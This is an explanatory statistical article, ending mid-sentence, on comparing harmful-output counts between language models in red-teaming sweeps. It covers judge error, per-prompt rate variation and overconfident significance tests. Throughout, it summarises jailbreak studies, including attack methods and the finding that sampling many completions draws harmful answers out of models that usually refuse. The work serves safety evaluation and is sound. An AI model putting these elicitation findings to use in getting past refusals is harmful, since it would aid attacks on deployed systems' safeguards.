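# Negative binomial tests for comparing harmful-output counts between language models, and the accuracy of moment estimates in large red-teaming sweeps

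## Counting harmful outputs and comparing two models

Red teaming a language model means sending it requests designed to draw out harmful text and recording how often it complies. Red teams once did this mainly to find individual failures. Now they also report rates, which researchers use to argue that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe this shift in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and doubt many of the conclusions drawn from it. A negative binomial test compares the numbers of harmful outputs from two models while allowing for some requests succeeding far more often than others. The simpler tests, described first, ignore this variation.

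### Prompts, completions and judges

A red team uses a set of M prompts, each a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website. The model's response to a prompt is called a completion. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and usable instructions on the next. A judge then labels each completion harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Sixty-six of the papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

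Some evaluations take one completion per prompt, which gives a yes or a no for each. Others take n completions per prompt, which gives a harmful-output count Y somewhere between 0 and n. The difference matters more than it may seem. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta. With one completion per request, their language-model judge found no harmful answers at all. With 100 completions per request, it found at least one for half of the requests. (An informal reading by hand put the figure nearer 42 per cent.)

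Let θ be the per-prompt rate, the probability that the judge labels a single completion to a given prompt harmful. Even a prompt with a small θ can produce a harmful completion if it is sampled many times. If θ is 0.01 and the completions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful completion in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Recording only whether there was at least one treats a prompt with one harmful completion the same as a prompt with sixty, whereas the count Y distinguishes them.

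### Binomial and Poisson counts

Suppose the n completions to a prompt are independent and share the same θ. Then Y follows the binomial distribution, under which the probability of exactly y harmful completions is

P(Y = y) = [n! / (y! (n − y)!)] θʸ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ.

Its mean is nθ and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is nθ(1 − θ). The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that have no fixed upper limit. It has a single parameter μ, which is both its mean and its variance:

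P(Y = y) = e^(−μ) μʸ / y!.

The binomial and Poisson distributions are nearly the same when harmful completions are rare. With 100 completions and θ = 0.05, both have a mean of 5, and the variances are 4.75 for the binomial and 5 for the Poisson. The Poisson approximation gets worse as harmful completions become more common. At θ = 0.5, the Poisson variance is 50, twice the binomial variance.

### Model A against model B

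Suppose a red team sends the same 159 prompts to models A and B and samples 100 completions per prompt from each, for a total of 15,900 completions per model. The judge labels 852 of A's completions and 980 of B's as harmful, which gives means of 5.36 and 6.16 per prompt. The rate ratio, B's mean harmful-output count divided by A's, is 1.15.

So B looks about 15 per cent worse, but even two runs of the same model would rarely give identical totals. Analysts use a significance test to judge whether such chance variation could plausibly explain the gap. The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, which here means that the true rate ratio is 1. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Analysts commonly conclude that the models differ when p is below 0.05.

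Two probabilities describe how good a test is. Its false-positive rate is how often it signals a difference when none exists, and its power is how often it signals a difference when one does. A test with a stated level of 5 per cent is calibrated if its actual false-positive rate is 5 per cent.

The Poisson comparison of A and B works with the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, written δ. On this scale "no difference" is zero, and swapping the two models only changes the sign. Here δ = ln(980/852) = 0.140. The next ingredient is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in that estimate. A sum of independent Poisson counts is itself Poisson, so each model's total has a variance equal to its mean, and the logarithm of such a total has a variance of roughly one divided by the total. The two variances add:

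standard error of δ = √(1/852 + 1/980) = 0.047.

Dividing δ by its standard error gives z = 2.99. Under the null hypothesis, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. The 95 per cent interval for the rate ratio runs from 1.05 to 1.26. A binomial version of the test gives a similar result (z = 3.08, p about 0.002). Power also looks respectable. If the true ratio were 1.15 and the standard error were correct, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference about 85 per cent of the time.

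A small p-value does not imply a large difference. MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium, grades chat systems on this kind of ratio, dividing a system's number of violating responses by a reference system's. A system is graded "Poor" if it has more than 3 times as many as the reference, "Fair" if it has more than 1.5 times as many, and "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. With A as the reference, B would fall well within the "Good" range.

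The p-value of 0.003 may also not be right, because the calculation used only the two totals. It would have given the same result whether A's 852 harmful completions were spread evenly over the 159 prompts or all came from a dozen of them. Whether an analyst can safely ignore that spread depends on how much prompts differ, which can't be determined from the totals alone.

### From one pair to a sweep

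Most red teams compare more than two models. In a sweep, a team tests many models on many categories of harm, using many types of attack (ways of rewording or disguising a request to get past a refusal), and then compares the models with one another. With 100 models, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Comparing each pair on every combination of 50 harm categories and 20 attack types takes 1,000 comparisons per pair, or 4.95 million in total.

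At that scale, small faults in a test produce many wrong answers. Even a calibrated test at the 5 per cent level would give about 247,500 false positives if no two models differed anywhere. Computing time also matters, because a method that takes one second per comparison would need 57 days on a single processor.

Actual evaluations are smaller than this example, but large enough to make it realistic. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models with 19 attack methods and 12 defences, using more than 3 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 49 models form 1,176 pairs, and comparing every pair under every combination of attack and defence would take about 268,000 tests.

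Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, tested whether 30 models with access to software tools would carry out unethical workplace requests. Each model ran 6,480 different cases once each, with no repeated completions, for 194,400 trials in all. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, presented a draft test of resistance to attacks, which MLCommons says covers 39 text models and 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Comparing every pair of those models takes 741 comparisons, or 8,892 if each category is compared separately.

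### Errors that no significance test repairs

A significance test accounts for chance variation in sampling. It does not correct a count that measures the wrong thing, which can happen in several ways.

A high harmful-output count may be due to the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They judged that only one of the ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. A model that answers such prompts helpfully gets a high harmful-output count without having done much harm.

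The two numbers may also describe different quantities. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues analysed, a new attack scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The study's researchers judged the most promising of 392 completions per prompt for the new attack, but only had a single completion per prompt for the established one. If a prompt produces a harmful completion 1 per cent of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one 98 per cent of the time, so a large gap would have appeared even between equally effective attacks.

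Judge error is harder to see, because it can survive a perfectly matched design. Let α be the true probability that a completion is harmful. Let TPR be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of truly harmful completions that it labels harmful, and FPR its false-positive rate, the share of harmless completions that it labels harmful. (This is the false-positive rate of the judge, not of the significance test.) With one completion per prompt and constant error rates, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate as

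E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems are equally safe, with α = 0.5 for both, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, yet one system has an expected score of 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures follow if the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Most of the judge's errors would then be missed harms on the first system and false positives on the second.

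Collecting more data makes this bias more misleading. With 100 independent completions per system, a gap between 0.46 and 0.60 gives a borderline z of about 2. With 10,000, the same gap gives a z of about 20, because the standard error falls while the bias stays the same. A reader who looks only at the p-value will then be almost certain of a difference that does not exist.

When harmful completions are rare, a small difference in the judge's false-positive rate between models could produce the whole observed gap, because most completions are harmless and so open to that error. Suppose models A and B both have a true harmful-completion rate of 5 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful completions from each. If it also mislabels 0.9 per cent of A's harmless completions and 1.75 per cent of B's, a difference of less than one percentage point, the expected counts are roughly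 852 and 980.

Judges in current use make far bigger errors than this. MLCommons reports that the judge in its draft attack test has a false-safe rate of 17.1 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7 per cent. If these are shares of the truly violating and truly safe responses respectively, a system that never produced a violating response would still have an expected measured violation rate of 29.7 per cent. Applying the same judge to every system, as Goel and colleagues did, does not fully solve the problem. Even if the judge had identical error rates on two systems, true violation rates of 5 and 10 per cent would give expected measured rates of about 32 and 35 per cent, and the ratio between them would fall from 2 to 1.08.

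Nobody has a general figure for how often a judge's errors differ between models, but Wan and colleagues found a clear case. They attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 with the same 520 requests and had eight automated judges score the same completions. For six of the judges, the two models' attack success rates were within one percentage point of each other. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, gave 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. Human labels showed little difference (4.2 and 5.0 per cent, p = 0.66), though they came from a single annotator.

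Ordinary labelling errors explain both reversals. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator had found for Llama 3, nearly all of them answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 completions that the annotator had not counted, most of them refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. The moderation tool agreed least with the human labels, yet its reversal was the only one of the two to stay statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing.

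*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports similar evidence from a larger set of human labels. On unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45 per cent on completions from Llama 3.1 8B to 58 per cent on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These figures understate the classifier's accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only completions that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most easy refusals. For comparing models, the difference in accuracy between the two is more relevant than the low accuracy itself.

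Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and, where the errors differ, correcting the rates with established statistical methods for misclassified data. Suppose someone has done this for models A and B and found every label correct. The standard error of 0.047 is still in doubt.

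## How harmful-output rates differ between prompts

Checking the standard error of 0.047 requires an estimate of how much the per-prompt rate θ varies between prompts, which takes more than one completion per prompt. A prompt with θ = 0.3 and a prompt with θ = 0.01 will both most likely produce a refusal on a single try, so only repeated sampling can distinguish them.

### Thousands of completions per prompt

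In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful prompts, without disguising them, and drew 10,000 completions to each request. They also recorded each model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking its most probable next token.

Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6 per cent of the prompts, but with 10,000 completions per prompt it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. The two figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent for Olmo 3 7B, and 16.6 and 99.5 per cent for the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B. A prompt with no harmful answer in 10,000 completions very probably has a θ below 0.0003. So about a quarter of the prompts are below that level for Llama 3.1 8B, and about four fifths are for Olmo 3 7B.

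Small changes in wording can also change θ greatly. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of each request. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a rate of about one in a million on the original wording and 0.19 on the worst rewording. Events that rare can't be counted directly, so they estimated the rates by sampling a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical shift, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were not unusual.

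These results leave little doubt that harmful-output rates differ between prompts. But a significance test requires a measure of how much the rates vary, which the share of prompts that ever produce a harmful output does not provide.

### The beta distribution and ρ

The usual way to describe a set of rates between 0 and 1 is the beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at θ is

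f(θ) = θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. When a is below 1, prompts pile up near θ = 0. When b is below 1, they pile up near θ = 1. If both are below 1 the distribution is U-shaped, with many prompts that nearly always fail to draw out harm, many that nearly always succeed, and few in between. Large values of both give a narrow hump around the mean.

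The mean rate is m = a/(a + b), and the variance of θ is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). The last factor is the intraclass correlation:

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

To see why this is a correlation, score each completion 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. Pick a prompt at random and draw two completions to it. Each score has variance m(1 − m). Once θ is fixed the two scores are independent, so any covariance between them comes from prompts having different values of θ, and it equals the variance of θ. Dividing gives

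ρ = Var(θ) / [m(1 − m)].

ρ is 0 when every prompt has the same rate, because the first completion to a prompt then doesn't help predict whether the second will be harmful. It is 1 when every prompt either always or never produces harm, so the first completion determines whether the second is harmful. This second formula holds for any distribution of rates, and the beta distribution just makes it easy to compute from two fitted parameters.

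### Twelve fits to the same 159 prompts

The most useful measurements come from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran each of 159 HarmBench prompts 10,000 times under 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The attacks were text augmentation, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, both at temperature 1 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token). The judges were the HarmBench classifier and a prompted language model. For each combination, they fitted a beta distribution to the per-prompt rates of harmful output.

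Five of the 12 fits appear below, all with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The mean and ρ follow from a and b.

| Attack | Model | a | b | Mean rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 0.201 | 0.169 |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 0.147 | 0.285 |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.682 | 0.322 |
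| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.267 | 0.625 |

The first row has the same mean as model A in the earlier example, 5.36 harmful completions per 100. Its ρ is nearly the lowest of the 12, but its prompts still differ widely. Under the fitted distribution, about a fifth of prompts have a rate below 1 per cent and about 7 per cent have a rate above 15 per cent.

Jailbreak-R1 and ADV-LLM have fairly similar mean harmful-output rates on GPT-4.1 mini (0.201 and 0.267), but their rates are distributed very differently across prompts. Under the Jailbreak-R1 fit, about 4 per cent of prompts have a rate below 1 per cent and practically none have a rate above 90 per cent. Under the ADV-LLM fit, the shares are about 38 and 11 per cent, so this attack works very well on some requests and hardly at all on many others.

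Across all 12 fits, ρ ranges from 0.056 to 0.625, and most of that variation comes from the attack and the model. For example, with text augmentation and the HarmBench classifier, ρ is 0.062 for Llama and 0.285 for GPT-4.1 mini, so ρ can differ between models even when the attack and prompts are the same. Changing the judge had much less effect on ρ. Replacing the HarmBench classifier with the language-model judge lowered the mean rate in all six pairings, by about 40 per cent in two of them, but never changed ρ by more than 0.04.

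That stability may not extend to very lenient judges. Nguyen and colleagues had three automated judges score the same 100 completions to each of their 50 requests. The share of requests with at least one completion judged harmful was 50, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the judge. With the judge that gave 100 per cent, no request had a measured harmful-output rate of zero.

The spread in success rates between prompts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM has the higher mean rate, but text augmentation succeeds at least once on more prompts when each prompt gets 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, text augmentation had succeeded on 93 per cent of prompts and ADV-LLM on 75 per cent. If the rates follow a beta distribution, the share of prompts still without a success after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵃ. With a = 0.37, ten times as many tries cuts that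 share by a factor of about 2.3. With a = 0.16, the factor is only about 1.4 because so many prompts have rates close to zero.

### How well the beta distribution fits

Feng and colleagues checked each fit with a chi-squared test and with data simulated from the fitted distribution, then combined the p-values. Nine of the 12 fits passed, with a combined p-value above 0.05. The other three had p-values of 0.032, 0.007 and below 0.001. The researchers attributed these failures to borderline p-values or to too many prompts with rates near 0 or 1.

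A pass is fairly weak evidence for the beta distribution in particular, since 159 prompts are not many for distinguishing between smooth curves. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues for the log-normal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Biroli bases this on repeated sampling of randomly perturbed prompts from AdvBench, another public set, on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In those fits, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B have similar typical rates, about 6 and 5 per cent, but one standard deviation multiplies or divides the rate by about 6.6 for Llama and only 1.7 for Qwen.

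The two distributions differ mainly at the safest prompts, where the log-normal has fewer prompts with rates extremely close to zero than the beta does. This difference matters a great deal when predicting the results of a million attempts. Actual models may also differ in how many such prompts they have. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) cites earlier jailbreaking data in which every prompt eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B, so there was no long tail of prompts with success rates near zero.

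The dispute matters much less for ρ. A prompt with a rate of 0.0001 and one with a rate of 0.000001 contribute almost the same amount to the variance of θ. Prompts with high rates matter far more, so missing a cluster near θ = 1 is a more serious error than fitting the far left tail badly.

A bigger reservation concerns what Feng and colleagues counted as one try. Each run generated a new adversarial version of the request, then a completion, then a judgement, so their θ is an average over many versions of a prompt. A red team that writes one version of each request and samples it 100 times doesn't average over versions, and luck in the choice of version adds to the differences between its prompts. For the same mean rate, its ρ will be at least as high as the one in the table, and usually higher. The gap could be large, given how far plain rewordings moved θ in the work by Angell and colleagues.

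### The same average with a different spread

Chouldechova and colleagues changed the spread in harmful-output rates between prompts by varying the decoding settings while holding the prompts and the model fixed. Decoding settings, such as temperature, determine how a model chooses the next token from its probabilities. The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 2 Chat on 100 prompts from the MaliciousInstruct set, sampling 49 completions per prompt under each of 49 settings. They later added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0.

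The 13B model's mean harmful-output rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and moved only at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts changed a lot. As temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to produce harmful output, while others rose from effectively zero to slightly above it. A repeat with 160 other prompts gave the same pattern. The smaller 7B model fit this pattern less well, and its mean rose more clearly with temperature.

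Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as a rise in entropy, meaning that the rates were scattered more evenly over the possible values. This is easy to misread as a rise in ρ. Under fully greedy decoding a prompt gives the same answer every time, so each θ is either 0 or 1. A mean of 0.2 then means that 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and 80 never do, and ρ is 1. When a higher temperature moves prompts away from those two extremes without changing the mean, the rates become more varied but ρ falls. (In practice, small numerical differences made even some greedy answers vary on the researchers' hardware.)

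*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar effect of temperature. It tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 68 per cent of the prompts, the model either refused all 20 times or complied all 20 times. In an analysis with another judge, the share of prompts that drew both refusals and compliance at a single temperature rose from 5.1 per cent to 23.6 per cent as the temperature increased.

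ρ depends on the attack and the decoding settings as well as on the model and the prompt set, so an analyst can't safely reuse a value from someone else's evaluation unless all four match.

### A few prompts that nearly always succeed

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled GPT-4o mini repeatedly on each of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, using the same template for every prompt. Software picked out direct refusals, and people checked the remaining answers.

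Feng and colleagues used one beta distribution to describe how rates differ across prompts, whereas Kher and colleagues gave each prompt its own to describe their uncertainty about that prompt's refusal rate. Kher and colleagues started each distribution at a = b = 0.5, which gives more weight to rates near 0 or 1. After r refusals in n tries, the parameters become 0.5 + r and 0.5 + n − r, and the distribution narrows as n grows.

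The model refused most prompts more than 95 per cent of the time, but there was a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2 per cent of the time. A single greedy run would have hidden some of this variation, because it gave a higher number of reliably refused prompts than the repeated samples supported.

A few such prompts can largely determine ρ. Suppose that 97 of 100 prompts have a harmful-completion rate of 1 per cent and the other three have a rate of 99 per cent. The mean is 0.039, a little below that in the first row of the table, but ρ is 0.74, about twelve times the value in that row. With 100 completions per prompt, those three prompts would produce, on average, 297 of the 394 harmful completions. This invented pattern is close to the one that Kher and colleagues describe, and a smooth beta curve with a single hump would not capture it. A Poisson or binomial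 test on the totals would treat those 297 completions as independent evidence, which leads to false positives.

### Similar prompts

Prompt sets are rarely varied enough to treat each prompt as a separate draw from the distribution of rates, as the analysis has done so far. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94 per cent of reworded requests, though about a third of the original requests succeeded in at least one wording. Success depended heavily on what the request was for. Requests for text such as ransomware notes succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, while requests for executable malware never succeeded. A prompt set with ten requests for ransom notes may therefore count the same weakness ten times.

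Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues tried to measure this kind of overlap in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2026). They converted prompts to numerical representations of their meaning and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. The statistic was 0.63 for the standard HarmBench prompts, the subset that Feng and colleagues used, and between 0.73 and 0.88 for four prompt sets from Garak, an open-source tool for probing models for weaknesses.

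For the Garak sets, they then grouped similar prompts and estimated one success rate per group. By that measure, ordinary methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping could also change a comparison between models. On one set, the raw success rates were 0.31 for Mamba 2.8B and 0.21 for Pythia 2.8B, but after grouping they were 0.26 and 0.24.

If the same factors applied to 159 prompts, the effective number would be between 28 and 122. The upper end seems more likely because HarmBench is less clustered than the Garak sets, but Llewellyn and colleagues did not estimate the effective number.

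Their method may also overcorrect. It assumes that all prompts in a group share one rate, but Angell and colleagues found that rewordings with nearly the same meaning can differ in rate by several orders of magnitude. But grouping cut the average prediction error for prompts held out of the fit by between 4 and 73 per cent. Both findings could be right. Garak builds many prompts around a single known weakness, and the two models tested were small ones from 2023 with no training to refuse harmful requests. A model with such training may react more to exact wording. Because ρ covers only completions to the same prompt, a correction based on it does not account for any correlation between similar prompts.

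### Older models and newer ones

None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. The fitted values of ρ come from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, and the decoding experiment used Llama 2. The newest model in the harmful-prompt tests is Olmo 3 7B, from late 2025. Kher and colleagues tested two GPT-5.4 models from March 2026, but on household tasks and web searches.

Better refusal training should lower the harmful-output rate for most prompts, as the contrast between Llama 3.2 1B and Olmo 3 suggests. Its effect on ρ depends on whether it lowers the rate for all of them. If every prompt had a rate of 0.0001, 100 completions to each of 159 prompts would produce one or two harmful completions in total, and no method could estimate ρ from them. If a few prompts still produced harmful completions nearly every time, as at least one apparently did with GPT-4o mini, ρ could be close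 to 1 even for a model that almost always refuses.

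## When differences between prompts make Poisson and binomial tests overconfident

Prompts differ in how often they produce harmful output, so two completions to the same prompt tend to be alike. The 15,900 completions from each model therefore carry less information than 15,900 independent ones would. Poisson and binomial tests treat the completions as independent, so their standard errors, including the 0.047, are too small, and the tests too often find differences between equally safe models.

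This argument applies only when the red team takes several completions per prompt, draws a conclusion that extends to prompts outside the test set, and gives each model its own prompts. When one of these conditions fails, the error usually shrinks, and the test can even become conservative. The comparison of A and B breaks the last condition, since both models received the same 159 prompts. The calculation is simplest when all three conditions hold, and the other cases require only small changes to it.

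### The variance of a prompt's count

Pick a prompt at random from a large population and draw n completions to it. The count Y varies partly because the completions are random and partly because the prompt could have been an easier or a harder one. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]).

For a given θ, Y is binomial with mean nθ and variance nθ(1 − θ). The average of θ(1 − θ) over prompts is m(1 − m) − Var(θ), and Var(θ) equals ρm(1 − m) by the definition of ρ. So the two parts are

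E[Var(Y | θ)] = n m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

Var(E[Y | θ]) = n² m(1 − m)ρ,

and their sum is

Var(Y) = n m(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The term before the bracket is the variance a binomial test uses. The bracket is the inflation factor, the ratio of the true variance to the binomial variance. The derivation requires only a mean rate and a ρ, so it holds without the beta distribution.

The table below gives the factor for two of the fits by Feng and colleagues, text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B (ρ = 0.062) and ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini (ρ = 0.625). It also gives the false-positive rate of a nominal 5 per cent binomial test comparing two equally safe models, each with its own random prompts. These rates use the normal approximation. The test assumes that z has a standard deviation of 1, but the actual standard deviation is the square root of the factor, so z passes 1.96 far too often.

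| Completions per prompt | Factor, ρ = 0.062 | False positives | Factor, ρ = 0.625 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 6% | 1.6 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 12% | 6.6 | 45% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 46% | 63 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 80% | 625 | 94% |

With 100 completions per prompt, even a ρ near the bottom of the measured range makes the binomial test unreliable. The Poisson test does very slightly better, at about 45 per cent, because the Poisson variance is a little larger than the binomial variance.

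If A and B had each received a separate random set of 159 prompts, with ρ = 0.062 for both, the standard error of δ would be 0.122 instead of 0.047. The z would fall from 2.99 to 1.15 and the p-value would rise from 0.003 to 0.25. The 95 per cent interval for the rate ratio would run from 0.91 to 1.46, so the data would be compatible with B being somewhat safer than A.

Dividing the number of completions by the factor gives the equivalent number of independent completions. For ρ = 0.062, the 15,900 completions are as informative as about 2,230 independent ones. Doubling n to 200 raises that only to about 2,380, and further completions of the same prompts cannot raise it above M/ρ, or about 2,560. For ρ = 0.625 the limit is 254, which 100 completions per prompt nearly reach, so a red team that wants a more precise average needs more prompts.

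Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warned about exactly this kind of pooling. Miller, who works at Anthropic, was writing about benchmarks in general. If each question gets several answers and the analyst computes one standard error across all of them, the result is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't settle on the right value however much data comes in. Miller's remedy is to average the answers to each question first and then work from the spread of those averages. In the notation used here, with pᵢ = Yᵢ/n for prompt i and p̄ for the mean over prompts,

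SE(p̄) = √[ Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (M(M − 1)) ].

This formula needs no estimate of ρ, because the pᵢ already contain both kinds of variation.

### One completion per prompt

When n is 1, the factor is 1 whatever the value of ρ, so differences between prompts don't make a binomial test overconfident. If every completion comes from a new randomly drawn prompt, each is harmful with probability m, independently of the others. A yes-or-no outcome with probability m has variance m(1 − m). That variance already includes the differences between prompts, which account for a share ρ of it, while randomness in the completions accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ.

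Many published red-teaming results use one completion per prompt, but they can still include repeated samples of the same request. A red team that sends each request once under each of 20 attack types, then adds up the results to compare models overall, has sampled each request 20 times. If some requests are more likely than others to elicit harmful output under most attacks, the 20 outcomes are correlated and the factor is again above 1. The relevant ρ is then the correlation between outcomes that share a request.

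Groups of similar prompts have the same effect. Miller's main example is reading-comprehension benchmarks, which ask several questions about one passage. The clustered standard error, a method that Miller took over from the social sciences, adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(simple) + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where N is the total number of scores, s̄ is their mean and the sum runs over all ordered pairs i ≠ j within a group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores in a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

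On Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one for the reading benchmark DROP, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H, also a reading benchmark. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Squaring 1.88 gives an inflation factor of 3.5, which for groups of ten implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. This falls within the range of ρ from Feng and colleagues' fits for repeated attempts on the same harmful prompt.

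With equal numbers of completions per prompt, clustering by prompt gives almost exactly the same answer as Miller's formula based on prompt averages (the variances differ by a factor of M/(M − 1)). An analyst can extend this correction to groups of similar prompts by clustering on the group. But it is hard to know which harmful prompts belong together, and Llewellyn and colleagues had to infer the groups from the meaning of the text.

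### A fixed list of prompts, or a sample

Both corrections assume that the red team wants its conclusions to apply to prompts it didn't send. If it only wants to know which model does worse on these 159 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same list and only the completions would change.

The second part of the variance then drops out, and the variance of an average prompt's count is n m(1 − m)(1 − ρ). The binomial test still uses n m(1 − m), which is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini, this factor is about 2.7, and a nominal 5 per cent test would give false positives 0.14 per cent of the time. For text augmentation on Llama, the factor is 1.07 and the false-positive rate is 4.3 per cent, so the test is nearly calibrated.

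Greedy decoding is the extreme case. Rerunning the prompt list gives practically the same total every time, so the true variance is close to zero, but a binomial test still uses the same standard error as it would for coin tosses.

Differences between prompts therefore make the binomial test overconfident for conclusions about prompts in general, but conservative for conclusions about only the prompts on the list. For models A and B, the p-value is about 0.0015 if the list is treated as fixed, and 0.25 if the same totals come from two independent samples of prompts.

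People disagree about whether to treat prompts as a random sample or a fixed set. Miller treats benchmark questions as draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population", because the particular questions are only a way to measure a skill. Kher and colleagues treat their harmful prompts as fixed, so all the uncertainty they report comes from repeated completions. This suits some of their research questions, such as how often the model refuses the worst prompt on the list, which wouldn't have a clear answer without a fixed list.

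Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that treating the questions as fixed is rarely appropriate. The exceptions are cases where the particular questions matter in themselves, such as a driving test with a published question list or a set of important open problems. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, with no randomness in either model's answers. B is certainly better by two on those 100 questions, but this is almost no evidence that B has greater ability, since another 100 questions could easily have shifted either score by five.

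Psychologists had the same argument in the 1970s, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revives it for claims about what GPT-4 can do. In its thought experiment, two experimenters each choose some nouns and verbs at random and test people on them. They find significant differences in opposite directions, and both results would replicate with new participants as long as the words stayed the same. The psychologist Herbert Clark called the mistake of generalising from such results to other words the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Similarly, a red team that reruns its own prompts with fresh completions may get the same ranking each time, but that ranking may not hold for other prompts.

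NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the choice to the evaluator but asks for it to be explicit. Its *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the items in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar items. In its analysis of the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual interval, based on the spread of scores across questions, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

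In red teaming, the standard error should include the variance between prompts, even though the prompts are not a random sample. People write them by hand or collect them from earlier attacks, and there is no listed population to draw from. This is the strongest objection to treating prompts as a sample, but hand-picking can also bias the average in ways that no standard error covers, so the sampling-based standard error is best read as a minimum. Treating the list as fixed makes the standard error even smaller, and readers will not take "B is less safe than A" as a claim about only those 159 prompts.

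A more technical objection has more force. If the prompts make up a sizeable part of everything the conclusion is about, treating them as a drop in an infinite ocean overstates the uncertainty. Let f be the share of the relevant population that the list covers. With simple random sampling from that population, the factor becomes

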